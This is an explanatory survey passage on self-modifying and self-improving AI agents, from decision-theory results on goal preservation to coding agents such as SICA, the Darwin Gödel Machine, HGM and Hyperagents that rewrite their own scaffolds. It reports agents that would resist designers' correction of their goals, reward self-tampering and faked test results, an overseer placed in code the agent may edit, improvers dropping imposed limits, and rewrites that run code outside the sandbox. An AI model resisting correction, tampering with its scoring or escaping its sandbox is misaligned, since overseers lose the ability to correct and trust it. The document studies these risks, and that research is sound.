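Demski and colleagues tried to prove similar results for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which selects the response an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. One version chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided the world responds only to what the agent does and not to how it is built, because any plan that includes a self-modification then has the same outward effect as some plan without one. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later self.

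A more realistic agent makes each decision as it comes up, so its decisions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, even though green twice pays more. To show that this agent has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems never arise. They acknowledge that the agent then trusts itself because of an unjustified assumption that its decisions are good.

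### Omohundro's argument that goals would last

A rewrite could change a system's goal as well as how the system pursues it. A Gödel machine may replace its own utility formula, but only if it can prove that the new formula is better according to the old one.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently capable agent would follow a similar rule. He made the argument in a conference talk on "the basic AI drives", which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions also pursue it, so the agent has a reason to protect the goal, whatever it is. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

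The same work describes exceptions in which a system serves its present goals by changing them, because of how someone else will respond. A very poor system might accept a marketer's money to start promoting the marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. An agent under threat of blackmail might gain by visibly changing its goals so that threats no longer work.

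### One rewrite, judged by old goals and new ones

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. At every step, their agent chooses an ordinary action together with a change to itself. It can change its policy, which is the rule that selects its actions, or its utility function, which scores what happens. The result depends on which utility function scores the future:

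$$\text{current goals: } E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{later goals: } E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

Here $h_k$ is what has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The only difference is whether the agent scores future events with the utility function it has now, $u_t$, or with the one it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$.

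Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug also lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which rates every outcome as perfect. Suppose it plays one game a day, gets a reward of 1 for each win and wins 60% of its games. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights on future games add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to play well, so suppose it wins only 5%.

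If the agent doesn't rewrite itself, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The rewrite's expected score is only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 under the agent's current goals, because the changed agent will lose nearly every game. It is 1 × 10 = 10 under the new goals, which count a loss as much as a win.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it judges the rewrite | No rewrite | Rewrite | Choice |
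|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | By current goals, but expects to keep playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By current goals, and expects its play to change | 6 | 0.5 | Refuses |

They prove that these outcomes are general. Setting every score to the maximum is always an optimal move for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid a harmful change, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's starting policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original goals, at least in situations it reaches. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on the agent foreseeing what a change will do and judging it by its current goals.

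The realistic agent's stability is good only if its goals were right to begin with. If the designers made a mistake in those goals, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it for the same reason that it refuses the rewrite. If they built it to learn its goals gradually, it may turn off the learning to keep its current goals.

Stable goals also don't prevent cheating. The chess agent's current goal is to collect reward, and it would collect 1 a day if it altered the chess program to report every game as a win. By its current goals, cheating is worth 10 and honest play is worth 6. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover this case.

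### Which assumptions can fail

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's policy is already optimal, so the agent has nothing to gain from improving itself, except perhaps using less computing time. Self-improving systems change themselves because they are not optimal. Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption by treating perfect rationality as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent, but an agent could rewrite itself many times before it gets close.

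*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the guarantee fails for an agent that doesn't always choose the best action. Such an agent can make the slightly bad choice of rewriting itself in a way that makes its later choices worse. These mistakes can build up, and in the worst case the agent's performance deteriorates exponentially.

The agent must also know what each change will do to it. Everitt and colleagues assume that it does, and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The usual theory of rational choice gives little help because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, it treats an agent as separate from the world. It also assumes that the agent can model its surroundings in full detail and doesn't need to reason about its own parts. A real agent is smaller than the world it has to model, and its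 own code is part of that world.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that a self-modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions. This assumption doesn't cover the marketer's payment or the blackmailer's threat, which are direct responses to the agent's goals.

Finally, all these arguments assume an agent that tries to maximise a definite utility function. An agent built around a language model usually has no such function. The online shop's bug-fixing agent has written instructions, control code and the tendencies that training left in its frozen weights, and these can conflict. It might delete its rule about customer records because the rule made a test fail, without comparing expected utilities. Omohundro's argument gives little reason to expect such an agent either to protect its rules or to resist correction.

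## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what tests well

Since 2025, several research groups have built coding agents that edit their own code, test the new version on programming tasks, and use the results to decide which version to edit next. The language model's weights stay frozen. Coding agents suit this approach because their scaffold, the code around the model, is an ordinary repository, so an agent that can fix bugs in other software can also edit itself. These agents rely on tests instead of the proofs a Gödel machine requires because nobody can prove that a change such as a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs. The benefit depends on how the model uses the tool.

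Most of the experiments use two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises ask for a single file written from scratch. Running either benchmark in full is expensive, so researchers usually test new versions on a few dozen tasks.

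### Letting the best version edit itself

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a fairly simple system of this kind. SICA tests each new version of itself and stores the code and results in an archive. The best version so far then reads the archive, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it, producing the next version to test.

"Best" here means the highest utility:

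$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per task in dollars and $t$ is the time per task in seconds. If the agent runs for 300 seconds, SICA stops it and halves the utility. Suppose one version solves half its tasks, at $2 and 120 seconds per task. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. Another solves 60%, but at $5 and 240 seconds per task, so its utility is 0.30 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.475. SICA would build on the first version, although it solves fewer tasks.

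The main run used mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. The agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so the agent soon wrote itself tools for editing selected parts. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

The rise from 17% to 53% probably overstates how much better the agent became at programming. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit lowered the early scores and that much of the initial gain came from faster editing. The scores were also erratic, falling from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rising to 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven points, so the highest of 16 scores is likely partly luck.

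A second run, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, brought little improvement. The agent often passed the question to a helper running on o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, which already did well without a scaffold. Some reasoning steps that SICA added may have interrupted the model's own reasoning.

SICA also has an overseer, a language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default and can send it a message or stop it. But the overseer is part of the code that the agent may edit. EURISKO had the same weakness until Lenat moved some of its code to where the program couldn't change it.

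### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to shape the ideas that followed. A system that always builds on its best version has few ways out of such a rut. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system, the DGM for short, that can go back to any working version in its archive. A cycle has five steps:

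1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, the fix it tried and the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
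4. **Test in stages.** Ten tasks show whether the child can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. **Store the child.** The DGM keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. It discards the rest.

The odds in the first step come from a weight $w_i$ for each agent $i$:

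$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solves, $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, and $p_i$ is the chance that the DGM selects the agent. The first fraction rises steeply as the score passes 50%, and the second shrinks with each working child.

Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. Agent B solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. The DGM picks B 73% of the time, although A scores higher. If neither had children, it would pick A 65% of the time. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked unless it has a perfect score, which leaves it nothing to improve on the benchmark.

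The agents can edit their own tools, prompts and control code, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In the later system Hyperagents, they can also edit the code that makes improvements. The DGM ran all its agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and recorded every edit for people to review.

Showing the hidden tests to the diagnosing model is risky because the model could propose a feature that contains the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this, although a separate DGM experiment did produce a case of tampering.

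### What 80 rounds of editing found

The DGM started with an agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. After 80 rounds, its best descendant solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it was tested on, up from 20.0% for the first agent. That was about the same as the score of the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

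In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap between the two final scores shows how inflated a score can be when the same tasks helped to select the agent.

The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agents gained a tool that shows selected lines of a file and replaces chosen text. They also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account in later ones, and using a model to choose the best result.

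Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A system that followed only the top score would have been unlikely to build on either. To check how much the archive and the self-editing each contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the DGM with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
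| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Keeping only the latest agent was by far the worst choice, because one bad edit then handicaps every later agent. The benefit of self-editing is less clear, since an agent that never improved could still make edits that raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points. Recursive self-improvement therefore isn't needed to explain most of the DGM's 30-point gain.

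The remaining 11 points are evidence that the edited agents were better at editing. The share of children that could still edit code also supports this, at 51% in the full system and 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. But the full run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the run with a fixed editor, and each was run only once on SWE-bench, so luck may have affected the difference. The Polyglot result is more reliable, since three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

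### How well the edits carried over

Useful edits should still help when the model or the tasks change, and those of the best SWE-bench agent did. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0% and the starting agent solved 23.0%. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark.

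The best Polyglot agent did much worse. On SWE-bench it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot itself, it beat the starting agent by only about one point when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Claude results suggest that some of them mainly suited o3-mini, the model used for the Polyglot tasks during the search.

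These scores are all out of date. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a 49-line scaffold that has a tool for running commands and little else. It solved 78% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the test, while Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, scored 80% with the same model. The DGM's edits helped the models of 2025, but newer models score far higher without them.

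### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this in their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM). For every agent with descendants in a finished search, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best result any descendant reached. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. A mediocre agent may therefore have better descendants than a high-scoring one.

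The HGM therefore rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tasks passed and failed throughout the clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks passed} + \text{tasks failed in the clade of } a}.$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, and the hat marks it as an estimate. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two children pass only 3 and 2 of 10. A's estimate is 11/30, or 0.37. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 7, so its estimate is 17/30, or 0.57. The DGM would start out favouring A, whereas the HGM comes to favour B.

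The HGM draws a random number for each agent from a range around the estimate for that agent, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide if the agent has had few tests and narrow if it has had many. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives little-tested agents a chance of being chosen. Always choosing the highest estimate would risk relying on a handful of tests. The HGM narrows the ranges as the budget runs out, so its choices depend more on the evidence.

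The DGM tests each new child on a block of tasks straight away, while the HGM runs one task at a time and can stop testing a child that keeps failing. The HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, whereas giving every agent 60 tasks would allow 13.

The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after adjustments to keep the outcome being predicted out of the estimate. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't isolate skill at self-improvement. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a clade may succeed because that code was a good starting point rather than because the agent was good at editing it.

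Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. These assumptions remove two things that made the original problem so hard, which were the long search for proofs and the machine having only one run that it could not repeat.

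In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and each had up to 800 tests. The HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. The HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, but it used less than half as much computing time (517 processor-hours against 1,231).

A longer run used all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, and raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading design by human engineers, solved one task fewer (39.6%) with the same model, so the evolved design was about as good as the human one.

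### Learning more from each failure

The HGM is better at choosing which agent to edit, but each edit is still based on one failed task. Several systems from 2026 give the improver more information or use a different improver.

In Meta-Harness, which Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, an outside agent edits the scaffold of the agent that does the tasks. The outside agent can read the code, scores and logs of earlier candidates. It is usually the stronger of the two, which can bring large gains for a weak model, but no stronger editor exists for the strongest model available.

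*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model edit the scaffold it runs on. The system first groups failures by cause. Two tasks that both run out of time go in different groups if one agent was repeating a broken command and the other was still exploring the files. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring cause, and notes what each might break.

Self-Harness tests every edit to the scaffold on two sets of tasks. The model sees failure records only from the first set. An edit passes if neither score falls and at least one rises, and the system merges all the edits that pass. The final scaffold improved both scores in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, GLM-5's score rose from 47.7% to 57.0% on the first set and from 42.9% to 57.1% on the second.

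The paper calls the second set "held-out", but its scores help decide which edits are kept. Those scores show whether an edit works on tasks whose logs the model never read. An independent measure of the final agent would need a third set that the system never used for selection.

The retained edits differed from model to model. The edits for MiniMax M2.5 added reminders to create the required output files early. Those for Qwen3.5 added checks for missing software and a way to stop repeating failed commands, while those for GLM-5 helped it keep its settings from one command to the next. These differences support the idea that a scaffold should fit its model, and may explain why the DGM's Polyglot edits transferred poorly.

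*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the HGM's search method but adds two kinds of edit based on comparison. The first compares one agent's behaviour on two tasks to look for a weakness behind more than one failure. The second compares agents from different lineages on the same task, so that an agent that failed can study the log of one that succeeded and adapt the useful behaviour to its own code. The system still uses the ordinary single-failure edit when it has nothing to compare.

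Suppose a task requires an agent to find the right file, edit it correctly and run the tests. After one failure, any of the three skills could be at fault. If the agent also fails a task that needs file search but neither of the other skills, file search becomes the most likely cause. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons raise the chance of fixing a real fault, provided the comparison is sound. Their simulations show faster progress, but they assume the better diagnosis, so they can't confirm that a language model diagnoses faults better this way.

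The benchmark results are more direct evidence. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the stronger model must account for some of that.

### Choosing changes without running the benchmark

Testing takes up most of the money and time in these systems. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT) has a language model rank the proposed edits and runs the benchmark only on the most promising ones. It raised GPT-5 mini's pass rate on part of SWE-bench Verified by more than 11% in fewer than three rounds.

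Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, go further with a system called ELITE, which never runs a benchmark task while it is improving. In each round it does the following:

1. It reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. It builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
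3. It discards versions that don't run or that break a required interface.
4. It compares the remaining versions to see which changes work together, overlap or conflict.
5. It writes a compatible selection into one new agent, which replaces the parent if it passes a short check that its tools and main loop work.

In one case, one version could read a command's full output, another could report whether the command had failed, and the new agent could do both. The DGM would have had to choose one of the two versions as a parent and find the other's feature again.

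ELITE, the DGM and the HGM each ran three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM selected agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. None of the three systems used the other two benchmarks during the search.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
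| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

ELITE scored within three points of the DGM and HGM on SWE-bench Pro, even though those two had used the same tasks to choose their agents. On the other benchmarks, the DGM and HGM's scores barely changed from their starting levels, which is a sign of overfitting. Both transferred somewhat better with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, but ELITE still had the highest scores on the two benchmarks not used in the search.

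This probably works because the starting agent was so basic. A capable model can identify from the code alone that replacing a whole file to change one line is wasteful. In the one run that Ren and colleagues traced round by round, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more changes brought it to 86.7%, but the score dropped twice along the way, and ELITE had no way to detect the drops.

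ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established human-written agent that had less to fix. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, or seven more tasks out of 60, and its scores on the two other benchmarks rose by eight and six points. This was a single run, but it suggests that the method can do more than repair a deliberately weak starting agent.

The simple checks were essential. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly worse than with no self-improvement. But the checks can only establish that an agent runs, and an agent that runs can still be worse at its job.

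Xu's experiment shows how this can go wrong. Four models each started with the 49-line scaffold. In each of five rounds, the model worked on 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete logs and scores, and rewrote the scaffold it was running on. The outer program accepted any version that ran and stayed within a limit on new lines, without comparing its score with the previous version's.

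This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average on held-out tasks in the five benchmarks from 55.7% to 60.6%, level with Codex at 59.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that had previously crashed or run out of time. On BrowseComp-Plus, a separate search benchmark, the score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because the new scaffold shortened command outputs that had been too long for the model to read.

A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made itself worse. In the first round it added code that deleted old messages when the conversation grew too long, which sometimes deleted the user's request. When that happened, the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna interpreted these long logs as a sign of pointless repetition, so over the next three rounds it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average score fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. The acceptance rule in Self-Harness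 would probably have caught the damage, but it requires running the benchmark on every proposed edit.

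## Changing the part that makes the changes

Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can rewrite their own tools and prompts, but they can't edit the human-written procedure that selects what to rewrite. That procedure analyzes one failed task at a time. If an agent would learn more by comparing ten failures, it can't make that change. Some later systems do compare failures, but only because researchers redesigned the procedure for them.

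The limit matters less in coding, where fixing bugs and editing one's own code take similar skills. Tasks outside coding mostly lack this overlap. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not necessarily help it edit its own code.

A second improver could work on the first, but then the second would be fixed and would need a third, and so on without end. Making the improver part of the code it edits avoids this endless series. The improver in version 5 then writes version 6, including the improver that will write version 7. Something still stays fixed, even if it is only the hardware and the objective.

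### STOP, an improver that rewrote itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small scale in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, using the language models of the time. An improver $I$ in STOP was a Python program that took a solution $s$ to a task, a utility function $u$ that scored solutions, and a language model $L$. It returned a new solution, $s' = I(u, s, L)$, which ideally scored higher. The first version, called the seed improver, asked the model for several improved solutions, scored them and returned the best.

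To improve the improver, STOP also needed a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues called it the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a collection of tasks, each with its own scoring function and starting solution. The improver's meta-utility is the average score of the solutions it returns when run on every task. If there are two tasks and its solutions score 0.6 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.7.

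An improver is itself a program with a score, so an improver can work on it like any other solution. STOP gave each improver its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The seed improver $I_0$ prompted the model for better versions of itself, tested them on the tasks and returned the best one as $I_1$. Then $I_1$ did the same with its own code.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions and labels each string by whether those positions hold an odd number of 1s. A program gets labelled examples, a few of them mislabelled, and has to predict the labels of new strings. While rewriting the improver, the model got only placeholders in place of the puzzle and its solution, so it couldn't tailor the improver to the puzzle.

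With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61% on new instances of the puzzle, and one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average over five runs. GPT-3.5 started slightly higher, at 65%, probably because GPT-4 wrote more complicated solutions that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's average then fell, and only three of its 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. Some of its rewrites replaced random strings in the code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver. Performance declined more slowly with the open model Mixtral, partly because it mostly made small changes, such as rewording prompts and adding documentation.

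STOP also had no archive to go back to after a bad rewrite. A model had to program well enough that its rewrites helped more often than they hurt. In 2023, only GPT-4 met that condition, out of a group that included two weaker models.

GPT-4's rewrites mostly borrowed from well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best solutions found and tries to improve each of them. Others split a program into functions and improved them one at a time, combined pairs of old solutions into new ones, or used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck and becomes stricter later. Researchers had published several similar scaffolds, but only after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model probably hadn't copied them.

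Zelikman and colleagues then ran one of the better improvers from after four rounds, unchanged, on five new tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. On 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the score rose from 21.2% with the seed improver to 75.1% with the rewritten one. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Both improvers used the same model and started from the same solutions, so this is good evidence that the rewritten one was better at improving solutions, but it doesn't show that it was better at rewriting improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues treat as a separate ability.

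Editing an improver can also remove its limits. Zelikman and colleagues wrote limits on model calls into the seed improver's instructions. Later versions often dropped these limits "for simplification", and STOP selected versions that ignored the limits because those versions scored better. Moving the limits into the description of the scoring function reduced the problem. In a separate test, 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4 contained code to run programs outside the sandbox, and a warning against this didn't lower the rate.

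### One program with both parts

The improver in STOP was designed only to make programs score higher. A hyperagent is a single Python program that combines an improver with a task agent, which does other kinds of work. The improver, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta agent, edits the whole program, including itself. They built this into the DGM's archive search and called the result DGM-Hyperagents.

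The starting program is deliberately basic. Its task agent calls a frozen model once and returns the output. Its improver has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The improver also receives the earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Each round follows the DGM's cycle, except that the hyperagent decides for itself what to change.

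| The hyperagent can edit | The researchers keep fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts for the task agent and the improver | The language model |
| Tools, and the code that reads the model's answers | The tasks and their data |
| Memory and records of past results | The evaluator |
| Error handling and the order of steps | The rule for choosing which version to edit |
| The number and arrangement of model calls | The number of rounds and the time limit for each |

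Zhang and colleagues fixed the right-hand column for safety, to prevent versions from gaming the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the system edit the rule for choosing parents.

The main experiments use the DGM's rule but measure scores against the average of the three best so far, instead of a fixed midpoint of 0.5. Suppose those three scores are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and none of the three versions has children. The old rule would give the best and third-best versions nearly equal weights of 0.98 and 0.95. With the new midpoint of 0.85, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38.

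### Results beyond coding

Zhang and colleagues first checked that the more general design still worked for coding. On the Polyglot programming exercises, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The hyperagents had no instructions written for coding, but both final scores were only four points below the DGM's after the same number of rounds.

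They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes the function that awards points to a simulated four-legged robot as the robot learns to move. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

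The table shows median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| The starting improver makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Only the latest version is kept | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
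| DGM with its coding instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten for these jobs | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at reviewing. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. Zhang and colleagues say that part of the gain came from learning that format. Choosing "accept" or "reject" by coin toss would score about 0.5. A human-built reviewer from an earlier project, The AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.630, which is within the full system's confidence interval.

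The same problem affects the comparison with a fixed improver. The fixed improver's median of 0.0 suggests that in most runs it never got the task agent to answer in the right format. That failure is weak evidence about whether the edited improver was better at harder changes. The robot scores are more informative because the fixed improver raised the score from 0.060 to 0.213, and the full system still did significantly better.

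The full system's best robot agents nearly always designed rewards that made the robot jump, while those from the rewritten DGM often designed rewards that only made it stand tall. A simple function that directly rewards height scored 0.348. But the overall differences between the full system and the rewritten DGM were not statistically significant in either job. On this evidence, an editable improver did about as well as instructions that researchers had tailored to the work, and its main advantage is that it doesn't require that tailoring.

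### Measuring the improver with improvement@k

A better final agent could come from a better improver or from a good starting point. To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. They take an improver $M$ and a task agent $A$, and let $M$ create up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants. $M$ itself stays fixed throughout. Of the agents it creates, they select the one with the highest validation score, $A^*_k$, and compare it with $A$ on separate test tasks:

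$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \text{test score}(A^*_k) - \text{test score}(A).$$

Suppose a task agent scores 0.20 on the test tasks. Improver M1 makes 50 new agents from it, and the one with the best validation score scores 0.35 on the test tasks, so M1's imp@50, the gain in test score, is 0.15. Improver M2 starts from the same agent and reaches 0.50, so its imp@50 is 0.30. M2 is the better improver for this job and budget, even if M1 came from a program with higher task scores.

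Zhang and colleagues used the measure to see whether improvers from the paper and robot runs would help with a new job, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. From each run they selected a hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. They then tested the two parts of these hyperagents separately:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | imp@50 on mathematics grading |
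|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Improvers from the rewritten DGM, transferred in the same way, had a median imp@50 of zero.

The transferred improvers had written tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for storing what they had learned. In one note, an improver wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers, at 63%, but rejected too many. Version 64 was more balanced at 61%, and the improver proposed combining the two. According to another entry, accuracy had fallen to 52% after a change made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the improver then corrected the prompt. These methods are not specific to paper review, which helps explain why they transferred.

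This is the best evidence in these studies that a system can become better at improving agents. The size of the effect is less certain, because the mathematics agents also started at 0.0. Part of the gain must have come from producing valid grades, which the original improver usually failed to do in 50 rounds.

The advantage also shrank with more time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the improver keep changing. Transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original hyperagent 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the score the system could eventually reach.

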